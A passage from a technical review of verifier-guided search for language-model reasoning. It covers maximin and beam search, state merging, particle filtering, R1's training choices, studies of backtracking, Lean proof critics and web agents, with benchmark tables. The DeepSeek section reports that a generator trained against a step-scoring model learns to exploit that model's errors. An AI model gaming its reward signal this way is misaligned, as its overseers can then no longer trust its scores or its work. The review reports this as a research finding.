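| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3 / 89.6 | 88.9 / 91.4 | 89.8 / 91.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | 63.4 / 65.8 | 63.2 / 66.4 | 63.8 / 70.2 |
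| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2024 | 6.7 / 5.6 | 4.4 / 7.8 | 8.9 / 8.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2025 | 2.2 / 3.3 | 2.2 / 6.7 | 2.2 / 7.8 |

The other baselines were greedy decoding, a beam search guided by the generator's own probabilities, and a version of best-of-N that also rewards similarity to the other solutions. Maximin search did best in ten settings and tied for best in four. It lost narrowly in the other two, once to PRM beam search and once to the beam search without a PRM.

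The abstract reports average improvements of 17% to 35% over PRM beam search. The improvements calculated from the published accuracies are smaller, from 3% to 28% depending on the generator and budget. Most of that comes from AIME, where one or two problems make a large percentage difference. On GSM8K and MATH, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Still, the method added only about 0.3% to the running time.

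The results depend on B. On 100 MATH problems, fixed values between 0.03 and 1 gave accuracies from 71% to 78%, while a rule that set B from the variation in scores within each solution gave 79%. When Joo and Klabjan added independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores on these problems, PRM beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. This shows that maximin search tolerates random errors, but it is designed to protect against shared errors, which the test did not simulate.

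### Merging copies and steadying the scores

Near-duplicate states also waste computation. Two states that differ only in whether they say "3 + 4 = 7" or "4 + 3 = 7" should count as one, but an ordinary search extends both. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system named FETCH. Each time the search extends a state, a small text-comparison model groups the new states by meaning. The search then treats each group as a single state with the highest score of any member. It keeps the members it hasn't extended and extends them if it returns to the group.

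Standard text-comparison models often ignore differences between numbers, which would cause the search to merge correct steps with incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their model to treat two states as equivalent if swapping them barely changes the probabilities of the generator's next steps. The correlation between the model's similarity scores and human judgements rose from 0.46 to 0.88 on GSM8K but only from 0.41 to 0.66 on MATH, so mistaken merges are more likely on MATH.

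FETCH also tries to reduce random variation in the scores. Correct solutions to the same problem could get very different scores, especially on hard problems, which made the search jump between lines of reasoning without finishing them. This jumping may help explain why best-first search so often ran out of budget in the tests by Cinquin and colleagues. One remedy is to average the scores of two verifiers. The other changes the verifier itself by retraining it with TD(λ), a reinforcement learning technique.

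Ordinary training on final answers gives every state in a failed solution a target of 0, even if the only mistake came at the end. TD(λ) mixes the final result with the verifier's own scores for the states in between. With λ = 0.8 and two later states before the end, the target is

0.2 × (next score) + 0.16 × (score after that) + 0.64 × (final result)

If the two scores are 0.7 and 0.8 and the solution then fails, the target is 0.27 instead of 0. This makes the training labels less erratic. But if the verifier consistently overrates a type of state, its inflated scores also enter the targets for earlier states.

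The next table shows accuracy and thousands of generated tokens per problem, without and with FETCH. On MATH, FETCH used only merging and two verifiers.

| Search | GSM8K, without | GSM8K, with | MATH, without | MATH, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first | 82.4% / 2.5 | 85.2% / 0.9 | 38.2% / 6.5 | 38.4% / 3.0 |
| Beam | 82.8% / 1.6 | 84.2% / 1.2 | 37.8% / 6.5 | 39.6% / 7.0 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% / 10.7 | 85.3% / 2.6 | 37.4% / 59.0 | 40.0% / 22.9 |

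Most of the token savings came from merging, which by itself cut best-first search on GSM8K from about 2,500 tokens to 900 and raised accuracy by 1.2 points. Adding TD(λ) to merging raised accuracy by another 0.7 points, adding a second verifier instead raised it by 1.2, and adding both raised it by 1.6. Beam search saved the least because it always extends a fixed number of states. The token counts exclude the verifiers' computation, which doubles when there are two.

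### Letting finished solutions correct early scores

Rollouts let a search use evidence from completed solutions while it is still choosing among early steps. In Monte Carlo tree search, low scores from later visits lower the average score of a dead end that the verifier overrated. If those scores come from rollouts and an exact check, the average falls even when the verifier always makes the same mistake on that state. If the verifier scores a dead end 0.7 and four rollouts from it then score 0, the average drops to 0.14.

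Without an exact check, the verifier has to score the finished solutions. It usually judges them more accurately than early steps, but it may overlook the same mistake again, which would make the rollouts appear to confirm the wrong score.

Rollouts can also cause false negatives, as rollout labels can, because on a hard problem every rollout from a viable state may fail.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. In the tests of FETCH, plain Monte Carlo tree search with two rollouts at a time generated about four times as many tokens as best-first search on GSM8K and nine times as many on MATH. It was 1.4 points more accurate on GSM8K but 0.8 points less accurate on MATH. A weighted vote over ten independent solutions reached 37.2% on MATH, almost the same as tree search, with about a twenty-fourth of the tokens.

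### When the verifier repeats its mistakes

The table compares the methods by the errors they address, the resources they require, and whether they help with persistent errors, which the verifier repeats every time it checks the same step.

| Method | Main error it addresses | Extra compute | Does it help with persistent errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGB | Moderate errors that build up with length | About H² moves, in sequence | Yes, if final checks are exact and no score is far off |
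| Particle filtering | False negatives near the cut-off | Little beyond N solutions and their scores | Only for a few steps |
| Entropic particle filtering | Overconfident early scores | Little, or one extra step per particle with look-ahead | It delays the loss of underrated states |
| Maximin search | Groups of similar overrated states | About 0.3% more running time | Yes, if the overrated states resemble each other |
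| Merging | Repeated work on copies | A small model, but often far fewer tokens | Only by counting copies of an overrated state once |
| TD(λ) | Random variation in scores | Retraining | No |
| Two verifiers | Random variation in scores | Twice the scoring | Only if the verifiers make different mistakes |
| Rollouts | Unreliable early scores | Four to nine times the tokens of best-first search in one test | Yes, with exact final checks |

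Particle filtering provably gives unbiased estimates, but only for the distribution that the PRM's scores define. If the PRM always underrates an approach, that distribution gives the approach too little probability. Suppose that 16 of 32 particles use fractions to solve a problem, that they are as promising as the rest, and that the PRM always gives them a weight 0.5 lower. Each round of resampling multiplies their odds relative to the other particles by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. After ten rounds, on average only 0.2 of the 32 particles still use fractions.

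Golowich and colleagues analyse a version that weights each particle by its new score divided by its previous one. If the PRM underrates the fraction-based states by the same factor of 0.61 at every step, the factor cancels after the first round, and on average about 12 of the 32 particles still use fractions. This formula requires no extra computation, but it helps only when the error stays constant along the solution. If the PRM underrates the approach more with every step, the losses add up again.

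## Reports from reasoning models, proof search and agents

Developers of reasoning models, theorem provers and agents also report how step scoring worked in their own systems. These reports show what is feasible, but they seldom establish what caused an improvement or a failure, because a new system usually differs from the previous one in several ways.

### Why DeepSeek dropped its step verifiers

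The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding mainly the final answer. Early in the project, its developers also tried a process reward model and Monte Carlo tree search. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* why they gave up both.

They had three objections to the PRM. First, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and people cannot label enough steps. Third, a generator trained against a PRM learns to exploit the PRM's errors, and retraining the PRM to correct them takes more computation and complicates the process.

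The last objection applies more strongly to training than to search. A search encounters only the false positives that the generator happens to write, whereas training makes the generator write them more often. Guo and colleagues accept that a PRM can help choose among finished solutions or guide a search, but they dropped it because its benefits during large-scale training were small compared with the extra computation.

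For the tree search, they prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and used a value model to guide the search. They then trained both models on the solutions it found and repeated the process, as AlphaGo's developers had done for Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so they limited how far the search could extend each state, which could leave the model stuck with mediocre solutions. Because the value model guided every step, the generator's progress also depended on its precision, and they found it hard to train one precise enough to keep improving the generator.

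Guo and colleagues give no measurements for either attempt and warn that their failures don't prove that the methods cannot work. They also write that tree search can improve answers when it uses a value model trained in advance, but their plan to make the generator and the value model improve each other failed.

Other developers have since built tree search into reinforcement learning. *DeepSearch* (2025) did so for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, choosing which state to extend next from the whole tree instead of walking down from the root each time. When the method selected a wrong solution to train on, picking the one the model had written most confidently worked best, raising the average score by 0.86 points over a random pick. When a model checks its own work, confident mistakes are the ones it is least likely to catch.

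### Judging steps inside one long answer

R1 has no separate step verifier when it solves a problem. It writes one long text in which it proposes steps, checks some of them, and sometimes drops a line of reasoning to try another. Its verdicts are ordinary sentences, and the training never scored them individually. For each problem, the training method sampled a group of answers and gave each one a credit:

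credit = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, for example, each right answer gets a credit of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The credit applies to the whole text of an answer, so an unjustified change of direction in a right answer gets the same credit as a justified one. Justified changes still become more common because they tend to appear in right answers. The method also doesn't use a value model, which is usually about as large as the generator.

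In this arrangement, unlike in beam search, an abandoned line of reasoning stays in the text, so the model can return to it. The model can also spend more effort on harder problems. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

R1 can still get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. On AIME 2024 it solved 79.8% of the problems in a single attempt, 86.7% by majority vote over 64 attempts, and 90.0% when one correct solution among the 64 was enough. New attempts therefore found solutions that the model's backtracking had missed.

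Training on outcomes seems to improve backtracking. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to imitate maze solutions produced by a program, then trained them further with rewards for solving mazes. They placed each model in about 2,500 dead ends from which it could reach the goal only by reversing its last move. The reward training raised the average probability of reversing from 0.7% to 15.4% for Qwen3-8B, and from 6.5% to 16.9% for SmolLM3-3B.

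The starting figures may be low because the solutions the models imitated presumably contained few wrong turns. Even after the reward training, both models usually tried to continue from a dead end. Qwen3-8B still assigned zero probability to the reversing move in 1,824 of the cases.

Recognizing a bad line of reasoning and recovering from it seem to be separate abilities. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters trained to imitate R1's reasoning. When asked whether a passage of reasoning addressed the right question, the larger models almost always recognized when it was about an unrelated one. But putting the same kind of passage at the start of a model's own reasoning sharply reduced its accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original level.

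In 28 of 30 examined failures where the largest model was given short irrelevant passages, it carried on in the style of the passage. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check details within the wrong line of reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a passage that gave a wrong solution or solved a slightly altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but still to no more than about half its normal level.

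These results support using a separate verifier, which can judge a state without continuing it. But the test is artificial because the models had not written the passages, and most of the models had been trained only by imitation. Saha and colleagues inserted a distracting step in mathematics problems and found that models trained on outcomes recovered more often than models trained by imitation, with gains of 4% to 29% depending on the model.

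### Giving up too early and staying too long

Several studies found that reasoning models change direction too often. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) called this "underthinking" and found that models switched between ideas more often in wrong answers than in right ones. *SmartSwitch* (2025) counted ideas that a model dropped within 100 tokens and found that this premature switching increased with the difficulty of the problem. According to *SteadyThought* (2026), models often reach an idea early on that could lead to the right answer, but then keep switching.

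*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found a similar pattern in 6,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to 60 AIME problems. The wrong solutions contained more revisions than the correct ones, and more bursts of revisions late in the text.

Frequent switching between ideas doesn't show that a model's verdicts on them were wrong. On a hard problem, a model will try more ideas that fail and get more answers wrong, even if it drops each idea for a good reason. To tell whether a model was wrong to drop an idea, researchers have to know whether that idea could still have worked.

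In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 11,718 solutions by Qwen3-8B to logic grid puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning problems, where software can determine whether a state is viable. A language model labelled each step as, for example, a deduction, a check or a rejection. Ordinary code then assembled the steps into a tree and computed the viability of each state.

They distinguish false rejection, where the model rules out a viable branch for a false reason, from abandonment, where it moves on from a viable branch without ruling it out. The table also shows how much of the reasoning went into dead ends, both in solutions that finished and in those that ran out of tokens. All figures are percentages.

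| | Logic grids | Game of 24 | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a false rejection | 20 | 11 | 52 |
| False rejections after which the model returned | 21 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Solutions with an abandonment | 44 | 60 | 38 |
| Abandonments after which the model returned | 43 | 71 | 22 |
| Tokens spent in dead ends, finished solutions | 25 | 32 | 50 |
| Tokens spent in dead ends, unfinished solutions | 58 | 46 | 65 |

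The model could have gone back to a branch it had wrongly rejected, but it rarely did, so its false rejections worked much like pruning. Li and colleagues conclude that these errors waste tokens without making the answer less accurate. Among solutions of equal length, those with a false rejection were no more likely to be wrong than those without one, probably because many of the problems can be solved in several ways.

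Comparing solutions of equal length may understate the harm from false rejections, because it leaves out any failures they cause by making solutions longer. In the median case, 37.5% of the solution's tokens came between a false rejection and the model's return to the branch. This estimate of wasted tokens is also uncertain, because when the model never returned, Li and colleagues counted all tokens from the rejection to the end, including work that may have been useful.

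The evidence on dead ends is stronger. On questions where some attempts finished and others ran out of tokens, the unfinished attempts had used about twice as many tokens in dead ends as the finished ones. In the Game of 24, the median was 3,180 tokens for unfinished attempts and 1,580 for finished ones. The model also returned to 23% of the dead regions it had left, usually ones it had never marked as closed.

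Four researchers in language processing checked samples of the labels. They confirmed 78% of the labels for unsupported steps, which include false rejections, but only 32% of those for abandonments. The abandonment figures are less certain than the rest because the text seldom shows whether an abandoned branch would have worked.

In about half of the steps containing words such as "alternatively", the model abandoned a line of reasoning that was already a dead end. Training a model to avoid such words would therefore discourage good decisions about as often as bad ones. *SteadyThought* tries to discourage switching only where the current line of reasoning looks promising.

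An external PRM was no better at finding the unsupported steps. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM was used to flag the lowest-scoring steps in the same solutions, and the reviewers agreed with 9% of the flags. This fits the earlier finding that PRMs trained on short solutions guide long reasoning poorly.

The model also found and then lost a complete correct solution in 31% of its failed Game of 24 attempts. A program that checked each proposed expression would have stopped those attempts when the correct solution appeared.

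### Proof search

Formal proof systems check every step. In Lean, a proof starts from a goal, and each step either proves a goal or replaces it with goals that together imply it. Lean rejects any step that does not follow. A language model that scores the remaining goals can therefore waste time, but it cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof of the formal statement.

A valid step can still lead to a goal that cannot be proved. Suppose a and b are whole numbers with a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 2, and the goal is to prove a + b ≥ 3. A step may replace this goal with a ≥ 3. Lean accepts the step because a + b is at least as large as a, but the new goal is impossible to prove, since a could be 1. Provers therefore often use a "critic", a model that estimates how likely a goal is to be provable or how many steps remain.

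*VERITAS* (2026) tested what such a critic contributes. After some initial attempts at a theorem, the critic estimates the chance that a search will prove it. If the estimate is below 10%, the theorem gets two rounds of search instead of ten. The table shows the results for two general-purpose language models on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a standard collection of formal mathematics problems.

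| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved with the critic | 212 | 202 |
| Theorems proved without it | 213 | 207 |
| Extra search cost without it | 41% | 26% |
| Extra calls to Lean without it | 59% | 47% |

The critic saved a lot of computation but lost a few theorems, as expected from a verifier with some false negatives. A difference of one theorem could easily be chance, and a difference of five is also small. Among theorems to which the critic gave at least a 60% chance, the search proved 11 of 13 with Claude and 14 of 18 with GPT-6 Luna, so the high estimates were roughly right. The critic also marked 9 theorems as false with one model and 12 with the other, and one of those 21 verdicts was certainly wrong, because the system proved the theorem. The system uses this critic to allocate effort across theorems, not to rank states within a search.

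*Reap* (2026) compared its prover, which uses Monte Carlo tree search with a critic, with a version that gave every state a predicted value of zero. Among the 193 problems that both versions solved, proofs averaged 17.4 steps without the critic and fewer with it. The comparison leaves out problems that only one version solved, so it doesn't show whether the critic helped to prove more theorems. *Compile to Compress* (2026) gives some evidence that a critic can help in this way, since a tree search guided by predicted values beat random search on most of its tests.

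*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) compared guided search with independent sampling of whole proofs, using the same 8-billion-parameter prover and the same number of attempts. With 32 attempts, search proved 84.2% of the miniF2F problems and sampling proved 82.4%. On PutnamBench, which uses problems from a hard university competition, search with 128 attempts solved 36 of 659 problems and sampling solved 22.

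A third system, Prover Agent, gives the model Lean's error messages instead of guiding its search with a critic's scores. It reached 86.2% on miniF2F with 260 attempts, compared with 87.1% for the guided search with 256. The critic's scores therefore added little beyond what a prover could achieve with Lean's error messages.

MiniF2F is now too easy to reveal much about critics, which can still save computation on it but can add few proofs. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a prover based on tree search solved 41.0% of the problems in 2022, and one with a critic that estimated the remaining distance to a proof solved 68.4% in December 2024. By March 2026, *MechMath* (2026) had solved 242 of the 244 problems. These systems used different models and budgets, so the rise doesn't measure the value of critics.

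### Search checked by programs

Outside formal mathematics, a language model can sometimes write an exact check itself. In *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), the model wrote two short programs for each kind of problem, one to list the legal next states and one to test whether a state is a solution. Ordinary search software then used these programs to look for solutions, without consulting the model about individual states. This solved every problem in four collections, including the Game of 24 and Blocksworld, after only a few calls to the model. The methods they compared it with needed hundreds of thousands of calls and solved fewer problems.

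This is unsurprising for the Game of 24, because a program can try every sequence of steps. With this method, errors can come from two pieces of code instead of many small verdicts. If the program that generates moves omits a legal one, the search misses every solution that depends on that move, in every problem. Developers can find such a mistake more easily than an unreliable score, though, because they can test the code on problems with known solutions.

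In LLM-Modulo, a design that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the language model proposes a complete plan, external programs check it, and the model tries again using their feedback. Stechly and colleagues used this kind of loop in the experiments described earlier, and GPT-4 still solved few problems when the actions had disguised names. The checker guaranteed that accepted plans were correct, but its feedback did not lead GPT-4 to a correct plan for most of these problems.

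An exact check can also change which generator works best. When Saha and colleagues had software block every move into a wall, the imitation-trained version of Qwen3-8B went from solving 7.6% of 500 mazes to 62.6%, while the version trained further on outcomes went from 13.0% to only 39.2%. The second version had been better at avoiding walls but explored a narrower range of routes, and variety matters more once software rules out illegal moves.

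Wei and colleagues also conclude that tree search works best where finished solutions can be checked reliably, as in mathematics with numerical answers or code with tests. They put typical gains in these cases at 10% to 40% over a single answer generated without randomness, a baseline that is easier to beat than repeated sampling.

Few tasks have rules that can be fully written as a program. A checker can confirm that a travel plan stays within budget, for example, but not that the traveller will enjoy it. Even with complete rules, a search still needs a score when the search space is large, as in Sokoban.

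### Agents on websites and in software

An agent acts on something outside its own text, such as a website, a set of files or a simulated house, so its state includes the condition of that environment as well as its reasoning so far. Wei and colleagues say that agents are usually scored on a combination of final success and smaller rewards for partial progress, taking into account the resources that actions use. On a shopping site, an agent might get partial rewards for opening the right category or putting a suitable item in the basket. Some systems also have the language model predict an action's effects before taking it, which avoids real consequences but adds another source of error.

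Zhang and colleagues tested how well verifiers can find an agent's first mistake. They trained their PRM, GPRM, on mathematics problems and gave it no extra training on agents. The table shows how often each verifier identified the earliest wrong step, in percent. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text simulation, WebShop has purchases on a simulated website, and GAIA has questions that require browsing and other tools.

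| Verifier | ALFWorld | WebShop | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 28 | 30 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 with AgentDebug, a method for tracing errors | 35 | 42 | 58 |
| GPRM, 14B | 46 | 51 | 67 |

Even the best of these missed the first mistake in a third to a half of the cases. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so stronger models may do better now. The scores also don't measure how often a verifier would reject good steps in a successful run, which designers would need to know before using it to prune a search.

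GPRM, the most accurate verifier in the table, also requires the steps that come after the one it judges. In mathematics the generator can write those steps, but an agent would have to carry out the actions or rely on a prediction of their results. This makes GPRM the hardest verifier in the table to use before an agent acts.

Returning to an earlier state is harder too. A search over text only has to reload the earlier text, but many websites offer no way to restore an earlier state, so the agent has to start again and repeat its actions. A best-first search that visits 30 states, each eight clicks from the start page, may need 240 clicks.

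Agents that can backtrack don't always do so. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo moves while they solved spatial puzzles one step at a time. On average, about a third of actions were backtracks, but most came from the weaker models. The two strongest models, GPT-OSS 120B and OLMo 3.1 32B, rarely backtracked, and their accuracy fell when the option was available.

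Some actions cannot be undone at all, such as sending a message, deleting a file without a backup or making a payment. A false positive then causes actual harm instead of wasted computation. If p is the chance that an action is right, taking it is worthwhile on average only when

p > harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

If a wrong purchase does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should buy only when the probability that the purchase is right is above 90%. This requires a calibrated verifier. If the verifier gives a score of 0.95 to purchases that are right only 70% of the time, the agent will buy, and with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9, it will lose an average of 2 per purchase.

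A high threshold will also make the agent refuse many actions that would have been right. One alternative is to make part of the decision with formal rules instead of a score. Wei and colleagues describe systems that use such rules to restrict an agent's actions, which removes forbidden branches reliably and with little computation. For example, a rule could block every payment until the user has confirmed the contents of the basket, however highly the verifier rates the purchase.
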